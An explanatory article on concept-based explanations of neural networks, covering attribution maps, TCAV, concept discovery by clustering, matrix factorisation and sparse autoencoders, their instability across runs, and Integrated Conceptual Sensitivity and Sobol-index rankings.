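# Concept-based explanations that link global and local views of a model, and whether people can interpret them

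## What do local, global and concept-based explanations each tell a user?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. Much of it deals with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of learned numerical weights that mean little when read one by one. An explanation method produces something a person can inspect, such as a heat map laid over a photograph, a ranked list of visual patterns or a handful of example images. Methods differ in how much of the network's behaviour they cover and in the units in which they describe it, so an explanation that answers one question well may not help with another.

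An image classifier is a network that receives a photograph and outputs a label, such as "zebra". The network consists of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The first layer receives the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The last produces a class score (or "logit") for every possible label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and the numbers that a hidden layer produces for a given input are its activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on interfaces for inspecting networks, describes the activations of one hidden layer as a cube. Two of its dimensions correspond to positions in the image, and the third to channels, which are detectors that the network runs at every position. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to more elaborate shapes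 and parts of objects. A layer in the middle of the classifier may therefore have activations that rise wherever a photograph contains stripes.

A local explanation accounts for one output for one input, such as why a classifier labelled this photograph "zebra". A global explanation describes behaviour over a whole class or dataset, such as what the classifier relies on for zebras in general. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Best of both worlds*, where a local explanation covers why a model diagnosed one patient with a condition and a global explanation covers why it gives a whole set of patients that diagnosis. Local explanations suit a decision-maker who plans to review every decision, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) note in *How do I fool you?*. A global explanation helps someone check a model before it starts making decisions with no human involved.

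In the literature, "local" and "global" can also refer to scale within a single image. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, call a concept local when it belongs to a patch of the image and global when it belongs to the whole image. A concept that is global in this sense can still help explain a single image.

### Attribution maps

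The most familiar local explanation of an image classifier is the attribution map, or saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One simple method takes the derivative of the zebra score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods alter parts of the picture and record how the score changes. For the zebra photograph, the map might highlight the animal's flank and leave the grass dark.

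An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not what it detected there, as Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT*. On a photograph of a zebra, stripes, black-and-white contrast, a short coat and the outline of a horse-like body would all highlight much the same pixels. *CRAFT* gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard classifier labelled "shovel". The attribution map marks some regions of the picture but does not explain the mistake. *CRAFT*'s concept-based analysis suggested that the score was driven by dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear while clearing snow. Part of the problem is that a map over positions adds up all the channels at each position in the cube of activations. As *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains, this merges the contributions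 of separate detectors into one number.

Averaging a thousand local maps doesn't give a global explanation, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next. The pixel 200 rows down and 300 across may fall on a zebra's flank in one photograph, on grass in another and on sky in a third. The average map for zebras would probably show a blur near the centre of the frame, which reflects where photographers put zebras more than what the classifier uses. Schrouff and colleagues make the general point that a pixel's importance is limited to its own image.

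A person who wants a conclusion about the whole class has to look through the maps one at a time and form an impression. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how accurate such impressions are in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then ran the classifiers on images without captions to find out whether each relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people recruited online saw sets of four images with their attribution maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. More worryingly, they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered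 only two kinds of map and three classes, so the 52% may not hold for attribution maps in general.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

A concept-based explanation describes a model's behavior using concepts rather than individual pixels. A concept is a pattern that recurs across inputs, represented in the model by a direction, channel or feature, and shown to people through examples or a label. Stripes, for example, can appear anywhere in the frame in thousands of photographs, so they can be counted across a class in a way that pixels cannot. Kim and colleagues built the best-known method for doing this, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

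A user who suspects that stripes matter to an image classifier first collects photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs. These need not come from the network's training data, and for some concepts 30 pictures were enough. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer, so each photograph becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The user then trains a linear classifier, a simple model that separates the striped points from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector of length one at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. Moving a photograph's activations in this direction makes them more like those of striped things.

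Now write f(x) for the activations of photograph x at that layer, h for the rest of the network (everything from those activations to the zebra score), and v for the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity of the zebra class to stripes, for that photograph, is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This is a directional derivative: the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move a tiny step along v. If it is positive, a little more "stripedness" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class for which this holds:

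TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photographs)

If the sensitivity is positive for 900 of 1,000 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. This single number describes the whole class, which the attribution maps could not do.

Any set of photographs, even a random one, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random batches. They accept the concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a well-known classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. The test is imperfect, since Schrouff and colleagues found significant scores for concepts that a model did not use.

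The choice of random photographs also changes the vector itself. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. But adding more random photographs will not fix a vector that mixes two concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such concepts entangled and points out that the score for one then includes the effect of the other, with no sign that it does. In a similar example from the original TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, so a high score for "CEO" may actually reflect suits.

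The score also does not measure how much a concept matters. It counts only whether each photograph's sensitivity is positive or negative, so a photograph whose zebra score barely rises with stripes counts as much as one whose zebra score rises sharply. The raw sensitivity for a single photograph does not solve this, because it is a derivative and describes only the effect of a tiny step. Schrouff and colleagues observe that a large value could accompany a rise in the model's predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

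### Supplied and discovered concepts

TCAV's larger limit is that it can only test concepts, such as "stripes", that a person has defined in advance and found examples of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that the range of possible concepts may be unlimited, that each needs hand-labelled examples, and that people may fail to pick the right ones. Somebody checking a classifier's "basketball" class would presumably test the ball, the hoop and the court. Using ACE, their method for extracting concepts automatically, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept was the players' jerseys. Of the 50 basketball training images they then inspected, 48 had a jersey in them.

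Even large sets of ready-made labels can miss concepts that a model uses. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared the concepts in its classifier with an existing collection of human-labelled object parts. The classifier had a concept for a ship's mast, but the collection had no label for one, and its labels for dogs were too coarse to pick out the blaze on a dog's face.

A discovered concept is one that an algorithm extracts from the model's activations without human labels. With a supplied concept, the user starts with a meaning and looks for a matching direction in the network, whereas a discovered concept starts as a direction whose meaning people have to work out. They usually do this by looking at reference examples, which are the inputs or crops that activate the concept strongly. They may fail, or agree on a name that is slightly wrong.

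Both local and global explanations can use either supplied or discovered concepts. TCAV uses supplied concepts for a global explanation, while *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies them to single images. In one of its examples, a classifier had labelled an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses discovered concepts at both levels. It treats a concept as global when it is important for a class, and as local when it is active for a particular input or important for the prediction on that input. A concept can be active without being important. For example, a grass concept may be strongly active in the zebra photograph but add nothing to the zebra score.

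To link global and local explanations, a discovered concept must summarise the model's behaviour over many inputs, so that "this class depends on stripes" is a claim about zebras in general. An attribution map does not do this, because it describes a single input. The concept's part in any one prediction must also be measurable and locatable, so that a user can find out how much of a photograph's score came from stripes and where in the picture they were. A set of similar-looking striped crops does not provide that information.

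*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to measure how much a concept contributes to a network's output. The simplest method rebuilds the network's activations from a set of concepts, sets one concept to zero, runs the remaining layers and takes the drop in the output as that concept's contribution. If the zebra score is 12 with stripes and 7 without, stripes contributed 5. A concept attribution map shows where the stripes are in the image, using a heat map for that concept alone.

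In most networks, figures for how much each concept or pixel contributes are approximations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed a classifier in which the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. For one picture of a school bus, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the score. Many classes share the same set of concepts, so a user can follow "yellow" or "wheel" from one class to another.

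### Faithfulness, intelligibility, usefulness and trust

An explanation can meet both demands on paper and still be a poor one, and "poor" can mean at least four things.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. If a zebra classifier relies on savannah grass, an explanation based on stripes is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible. A major concern for Fel and colleagues is that the extracted concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones the model uses. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation, partly because they rest on different interpretations of what the explanation implies about the model.

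Intelligibility is how well the intended reader can understand the explanation. A printed list of the numbers in a concept's direction might be accurate but meaningless to a reader, while six image crops of striped hide are easy to understand. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, treat faithfulness and intelligibility as independent and argue that a useful explanation needs a minimum of each. They acknowledge that the faithfulness requirement is contested, since some researchers think an approximate explanation can be good enough for a particular user and task. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), however, warns that an explanation that convinces people without being faithful may be the worst case.

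An explanation is useful if it helps someone do something, such as predict the model's output on new inputs or find a fault. Kim and colleagues showed a doctor TCAV results for a model that grades diabetic eye disease. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a relatively high score for the mild grade, and the model often rated mild cases as moderate. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to put less weight on this type of aneurysm. This is one expert's reaction to supplied concepts, and nobody measured whether the model or her decisions improved.

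An explanation can raise a person's trust in a model, meaning their willingness to rely on it, for bad reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated an explanation that imitated its predictions using more acceptable features, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when shown this explanation than when shown its actual rules. Because features correlate with each other, an explanation can closely reproduce a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them.

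Trust in a model is useful only if it tracks whether the model is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 25 participants in each condition judged a language model's answers to hard exam problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who also read an argument for the answer accepted 75% of correct answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer. They also accepted more wrong answers, about 58% compared with 53%, though with groups this small the five-point gap could be chance. Appropriate reliance would mean accepting more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

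## How are concepts discovered without human labels?

Like TCAV, every method for discovering concepts starts from the activations that many images, or pieces of images, produce at one layer of a trained network. An algorithm then searches these activations for recurring patterns. The main approaches are clustering, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders.

### Clustering image segments

ACE, the method that picked out jerseys in the "basketball" class, finds concepts by clustering. Ghorbani and colleagues thought "concept" was hard to define precisely, so they set three requirements. For meaningfulness, an example must make sense on its own, as a patch of striped hide does but a single pixel does not, and different people must read similar meanings into it. For coherency, a concept's examples must look like each other and unlike those of other concepts. For importance, the concept must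 be necessary for the model to predict the class correctly.

To explain the zebra class, a user starts with about 50 photographs of zebras. ACE cuts each one into segments using SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It does this at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph, to capture whole objects, parts and textures, so 50 photographs yield 7,250 segments. ACE resizes each segment to the classifier's normal input size, runs it through the network and records the activations.

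Images that produce similar activations in the later layers of a good classifier also tend to look alike to people, so ACE groups the segments by their activations using k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the activations, assigns each segment to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps. Each cluster is a candidate concept. ACE then drops segments that lie far from their cluster's centre. For example, asphalt forms its own cluster because it appears in almost every photograph of a police van, but a patch of grass from a single photograph should be dropped because it is unlike the other segments. Finally, ACE gives each cluster a TCAV score, using the cluster's segments in place of examples that a user would otherwise have collected.

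Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of a widely used image classifier. When they removed the five highest-scoring concepts from photographs that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them. They also pasted pieces of each class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network gave the right label more than 80% of the time, so for those classes the pieces were enough even without their usual arrangement.

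ACE's main limitation is that it assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, so a segment showing striped legs in tall grass has to count as either stripes or grass. ACE also fills the space around each segment's irregular outline with a fixed value. Fel and colleagues warn in *CRAFT* that this could bias the explanation.

### Factorising activations

*CRAFT* avoids the filling by using rectangular crops, which modern classifiers often encounter in training anyway. For each crop, it averages the activations over all positions, leaving one number per channel. Grass at the top of a crop and grass at the bottom therefore give much the same numbers. Stacking these rows produces a table A, with one row per crop and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, such that

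A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, represented as a pattern of activation across the channels. Each row of U contains the coefficients for one crop, which measure how much of each concept is in that crop. The user chooses the number of concepts, and the algorithm adjusts U and W to minimize the squared differences between A and UWᵀ.

Suppose a layer has three channels and the user supplies three crops. Two concepts, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), are enough to rebuild all three crops exactly:

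| Crop | Activations (row of A) | Coefficient of concept 1 | Coefficient of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra's flank | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Striped legs in grass | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is the sum of the two concepts: (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). Somebody looking at the crops with the highest coefficients would probably name the concepts "stripes" and "grass". With two clusters, k-means would group the legs with the grass, because their activations are closer to the grass than to the flank, so the explanation would omit the stripes in that crop.

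For a new photograph, *CRAFT* keeps W fixed instead of repeating the factorisation, and finds the non-negative coefficients u that bring uWᵀ as close as possible to the photograph's activations. This is a standard calculation called non-negative least squares. If the activations are (4, 3, 3), the coefficients are 2 for stripes and 1 for grass. Real activations rarely fit exactly, so the concepts leave part of them unexplained.

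Because no number is negative, concepts can add to each other but never cancel out, so the algorithm tends to find parts of things. The method requires activations that are never negative, which many networks have because they apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After finding the concepts, *CRAFT* estimates their importance with Sobol indices, which measure how much each concept affects the output, and locates them with concept attribution maps.

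### Sparse autoencoders

*CRAFT* builds a small set of concepts for each class, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually learns one large dictionary for a whole dataset, often with several times as many concepts as the layer has dimensions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain why a layer might need so many in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A layer with 512 dimensions can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. A network that represents more features than that must use overlapping directions, which causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs to find these directions in language models. At about the same time, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

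An SAE has an encoder, which turns activations into feature values, and a decoder, which turns the feature values back into activations. For activations a, the standard version is

z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

Here E, D, b and c are numbers that the SAE learns. The list z holds one value per feature, and most of these values should be zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so D is the concept dictionary. The output â is the SAE's reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimises

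loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant λ. Suppose setting a feature to 0.5 would reduce the squared error by 0.3. If λ is 0.1, this adds only 0.05 to the penalty, so the feature is worth using. If λ is 1, it adds 0.5, and training pushes the feature towards zero. The SAE could also lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by making their values tiny and the directions in D very long, so Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at one.

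The penalty also shrinks the features that ought to be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the user sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Large SAEs tend to accumulate dead features, which never activate. Up to 90% of features died in some of the paper's tests, but changes to the starting values and the loss reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE.

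### Dictionary learning as a common framework

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that clustering, factorisation and SAEs all address the same problem, called dictionary learning. Each method looks for a dictionary V and coefficients U that make ‖A − UVᵀ‖² small, but the methods place different restrictions on U and V. The framework also covers principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique that some concept methods use.

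| Method | Restriction | What a concept is | Concepts per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | The centre of a cluster | One |
| PCA | The concepts are at right angles to each other | A direction in which the data vary a lot | Nearly all, with positive or negative coefficients |
| NMF (*CRAFT*) | U and V contain no negative numbers | A part that adds to other parts | Several |
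| SAE | A neural network computes U, and few entries in each row are non-zero | A feature from a large dictionary | A few out of thousands or more |

Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the last layer of three image classifiers and found a trade-off between accuracy and stability. PCA rebuilt the activations most accurately, as the mathematics guarantees, but its concepts changed the most when extracted from different subsets of the images. K-means was the most stable and the least accurate, and NMF fell between the two on both. PCA can also overlook a dog's head as a concept for the "dog" class if every photograph contains one, because it looks for variation.

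The concepts a user sees therefore depend partly on the network and partly on the restriction the method imposes. For the same network, ACE might report a cluster of "legs in grass" where CRAFT reports stripes and grass separately.

### Choices the user has to make

The choice of layer affects which kinds of concepts are found. Ghorbani and colleagues note that earlier layers are better for grouping textures and colours and later ones for grouping objects, and they chose a late layer as a compromise. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, hoping to find many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next piece of text.

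An image classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer, so the activations of images from one class draw closer together in the later layers, and distinct concepts can merge. *CRAFT* deals with this by splitting unclear concepts. For example, if the top crops for one zebra concept are a mixture of flanks, manes and grass, *CRAFT* takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept, records their activations at an earlier layer and factorises them again. This might separate the flanks from the manes. The user can repeat the process to build a hierarchy of concepts and sub-concepts, and people in Fel and colleagues' experiments found the sub-concepts more coherent. However, a sub-concept's coefficient is not simply a share of its parent's, because the two come from different layers.

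The number of concepts affects how fine-grained they are. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of two sizes on the same image model. With about 3,000 directions, their method found a single "Golden Retriever" concept. With about 12,000, it found six related concepts, including fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Two standard kinds of SAE kept almost the same broad retriever concept at both sizes, so size alone did not cause the split. Reconstruction error cannot be used to determine the right number of concepts because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each one its own feature, without revealing any structure.

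The choice of images also affects which concepts are found. *CRAFT* uses the photographs that the model labels "zebra", including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the model and not the human labels. With only correctly classified photographs, the user could miss the concept behind the mistakes. The images can then be cut into segments or crops. A segment isolates a part but needs artificial filling around it, while a crop keeps the natural surroundings, so it may mix stripes with the grass behind them. SAEs for image models usually avoid cutting, because they can use the activations at each position of the whole image.

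### Different runs can produce different dictionaries

Even if two users make all the same choices, they may get different concepts, because SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched features between the two SAEs by comparing their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for a small language model, and 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

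More features and a higher k reduced the overlap between the features found in different runs, while longer training increased it. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than SAEs with the sparsity penalty. Features that appeared in only one run were harder to describe on average, but many still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run was unrelated. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a feature will appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

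Image models have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured the average similarity between matched concepts from different runs on DINOv2, a large image model. It was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and about 0.93 for two variants of NMF. However, the NMF variants captured only 55% and 67% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 90% for the SAE. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good match in another. This instability affects both global and local explanations. Within one run, the summary of the rabbit class would agree with the explanation of a single rabbit photograph because both use the same dictionary, but a second run could contradict both.

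To stabilise the concepts, Fel and colleagues required each one to be a weighted average of real activations, so that it could not fall outside the range of the data. In practice, they used weighted averages of 32,000 cluster centres and allowed each concept to move slightly away from its average. This raised the similarity between runs to 0.93 with almost no loss of accuracy.

Archetypal SAEs may agree across runs because they start from the same dictionary rather than because of the averaging rule. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) noticed in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run of an archetypal SAE started with the cluster centres as its dictionary, whereas ordinary SAEs started with different random dictionaries. Using DINOv2 and photographs of rabbits, they measured the average distance between matched concepts, where zero means identical dictionaries. The distance was 0.43 for ordinary SAEs,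 0.24 for archetypal ones, and 0.07 for ordinary SAEs that started from the cluster centres. In a language model, archetypal SAEs with random starts became similar to each other more slowly than ordinary ones did. The experiments covered one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with no search over settings, so the rule could still help elsewhere. But when runs start from the same dictionary, their agreement is weak evidence that the concepts reflect the network.

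Other researchers have changed how SAEs learn. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung tied each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. Choi and colleagues suspected that the encoder was the problem, because it estimates all the coefficients in a single quick pass. They replaced it with a separate optimisation for each input, much as *CRAFT* does for a new photograph. Across two image models and two language models, the average similarity between matched concepts was 0.84, about 18% above the average of six kinds of SAE but only 2% above the best of them. The coefficients improved more, by 13% over the best competitor. This method takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

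How much the instability matters depends on which concepts change. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. These unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them barely worsened the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones.

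As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise, but each SAE divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A user who can train several SAEs could therefore keep the concepts that recur, although this result comes from a language model and image concepts may behave differently.

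## How can one set of concepts explain both a class and a single image?

Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity and *CRAFT* each use one set of concepts both to explain single predictions and to summarise a class. Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity uses concepts it is given, while *CRAFT* uses concepts it discovers.

### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

TCAV's sensitivity for a single photograph is a slope, which can be close to zero even for a concept that matters a great deal. Suppose stripes raise the probability of "zebra" from 0.1 to 0.99. At 0.99, slightly more stripes can barely raise the probability, so the sensitivity is tiny. Integrated gradients, an established method for making attribution maps, avoids this problem for pixels by adding up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the real input. The baseline is an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image. Schrouff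 and colleagues applied the same idea to concept directions and called the result Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS).

Write a for the photograph's activations, a′ for the baseline's activations, v for the concept activation vector and h for the rest of the network, which here outputs a probability. Then

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt

The first factor is how far the photograph lies from the baseline in the concept's direction. The second is the average slope of the output in that direction along the straight line between them. If the photograph lies 4 units further towards stripes than the baseline and the average slope is 0.1, ICS is 0.4, so stripes account for 40 percentage points of the zebra probability. The score is also positive when both factors are negative, which can happen when a photograph lacks something that would have counted against the class. For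 the global explanation, Schrouff and colleagues average ICS over the photographs of a class.

The integral disappears with what Schrouff and colleagues call a concept-forgetting baseline. This is the photograph's own activations with some of the concept subtracted: a′ = a − λv, where λ sets how much to remove. The line from a′ to a now runs exactly along v, so the slopes add up to the whole change in the output:

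ICS = λ ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + tλv) · v dt = h(a) − h(a′)

If the zebra probability is 0.9 for the original activations and 0.3 after subtracting stripes, ICS is 0.6.

The user still has to choose λ. If λ is very small, no concept changes the prediction and all the scores are close to zero. If it is very large, removing almost any direction disrupts the prediction, so every concept seems relevant. Schrouff and colleagues left tuning λ to future work but also proposed a version that sets it automatically by moving the activations to the boundary between the concept's examples and the random images.

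Subtracting a vector from the activations also differs from removing stripes from the animal, because the altered activations may not match those of any photograph. Schrouff and colleagues found images that looked identical to the original but whose activations fell on the opposite side of the concept boundary, and the model's prediction did not change. ICS therefore measures the effect of a direction inside the network, which may differ from the effect of the visible pattern.

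Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the pixel attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. ICS scores need not add up this way, because concept vectors can overlap and can miss directions that the network uses. For example, if "striped" and "zebra" had the same vector, and it accounted for a rise of 0.8 in the probability, each would score 0.8 and the total would be 1.6. Even a single score can fall outside the range of possible changes in probability, although Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw values above 1. Users can compare ICS scores with each other, but the scores are not shares of a prediction.

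### The coloured-bars test

To check whether ICS gives the right answer, Schrouff and colleagues needed a network whose predictions they could already explain. They trained a small network on noisy images of a single red or green bar to predict whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. It was right on every test image. The bar's colour was unrelated to the label, and changing it altered the network's output by only about 0.001 on average. Yet a linear classifier could identify the colour perfectly from the activations at all three layers, so the network encoded colour without using it.

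TCAV nevertheless marked colour as significant in two of the three layers. The slopes for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV ignores their size. If a negligible slope has the same sign for nearly every image, the score is close to 0 or 1, when an irrelevant concept should score about 0.5. Retraining the vector on a different sample of images could flip the score from one extreme to the other. ICS gave colour a score close to zero and gave orientation about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. These scores are correct for both single images and the class.

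A harder test used photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. One network classified the object and another classified the scene, so each object concept should matter only to the first. ICS again gave relevant concepts positive scores and irrelevant ones scores near zero.

However, ICS works less well when the user has few examples of a concept. In a layer with many dimensions, many directions can separate a small set of examples from random images, and most of these directions will be poor estimates of the concept. On the bars, reducing the number of examples per dimension from 30 to 0.1 cut the gap between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. With larger networks, some scores fell below 0.1%. Adding flipped, brightened and recoloured copies of the examples helped in most layers.

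A poor concept vector can greatly shrink a concept's score. In the special case of the last layer of a two-class model with a neutral baseline, ICS equals cos²θ × (p − 0.5), where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between the concept vector and the direction the layer uses to separate the classes. If a concept lies along that direction but its estimated vector is 60 degrees off, its score is a quarter of what it should be. A near-zero score may therefore mean either that the network ignores the concept or that the user's vector is poor.

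Baselines can mislead too. The orientation network classified a white image as vertical with 100% probability, even though the image seems to contain no information about bars. With that image as the baseline, a correctly classified vertical bar has no change in probability to explain. The difference between relevant and irrelevant concepts was fairly consistent across baselines, so concept rankings are probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

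Ordinary photographs have no known correct scores to compare against, but the results were at least plausible. For the "basketball" class, TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey a score of 1 each, while ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey. TCAV also gave scores of 0.85 and 0.91 to concepts for the players' perceived gender and race, but under ICS these concepts were indistinguishable from vectors trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the model is unbiased. They also compared the scores for three hand-picked zebra photographs with those for 100 zebra photographs. As the animal filled more of the frame, the score for stripes rose and the score for "horse" fell, and in a close-up the score for stripes was higher than was typical of the class. This comparison is possible because the scores for a single image and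 for the class use the same concept and scale.

*Visual-TCAV* also shows where in the image a supplied concept appears, which ICS does not. It applies integrated gradients to all the activations in a layer and keeps only the positive attributions. It then weights these by how strongly each channel responds to the concept and how strongly the concept appears at each position. The sum is the concept's contribution to one prediction, and the average over a few hundred images is the global score. These contributions don't add up to the prediction either, because related concepts such as "car" and "wheel" draw on the same activations. Since the method discards negative attributions, it also cannot show that a concept counted against a class.

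### Ranking discovered concepts with Sobol indices

To estimate the importance of *CRAFT*'s concepts, Fel and colleagues randomly vary the concepts' strength and measure how much the class score changes. They avoided gradients because these are noisy in large networks, and more so in layers far from the output.

Take the photograph from the factorisation example, with a coefficient of 2 for stripes and 1 for grass. *CRAFT* draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept and multiplies the coefficients by these numbers, called masks. Masks of 0.5 and 0 would halve the stripes and remove the grass. The method rebuilds the activations from the new coefficients, runs the remaining layers and records the class score Y. After many draws, the total Sobol index of concept i is

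Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | every mask except Mᵢ) ] ÷ Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the class score when only concept i varies and the other concepts are held at random strengths, averaged over many settings of those other concepts. The denominator is the variance when all the concepts vary together. An index near 0 means that changing the concept makes almost no difference, and an index near 1 means that it is involved in nearly all the variation. *CRAFT* estimates the numerator from pairs of runs in which only concept i's mask differs.

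A concept's total index includes its interactions with other concepts. Suppose a class score is the product of two masks, one for stripes and one for a horse-like body, so that neither concept has any effect without the other. Varying stripes alone, averaged over the body's strength, accounts for 3/7 of the variance, and the same holds for the body. The remaining 1/7 comes from their interaction. The total index counts this part for both concepts, so each gets 4/7, or about 0.57, and the two indices add up to more than 1.

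Variance also has no sign, so a concept that lowers the zebra score can have the same Sobol index as one that raises it. The user has to determine the direction another way.

Fel and colleagues compared this ranking with TCAV's on 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They removed concepts from the reconstructed activations in order of importance and tracked the class score. The score fell faster with the Sobol ranking, both for *CRAFT*'s own concepts and for concepts from PCA and two other kinds of factorisation. For this reason, *FACE* (2025), a later concept-discovery method, also ranks concepts by the total Sobol index.

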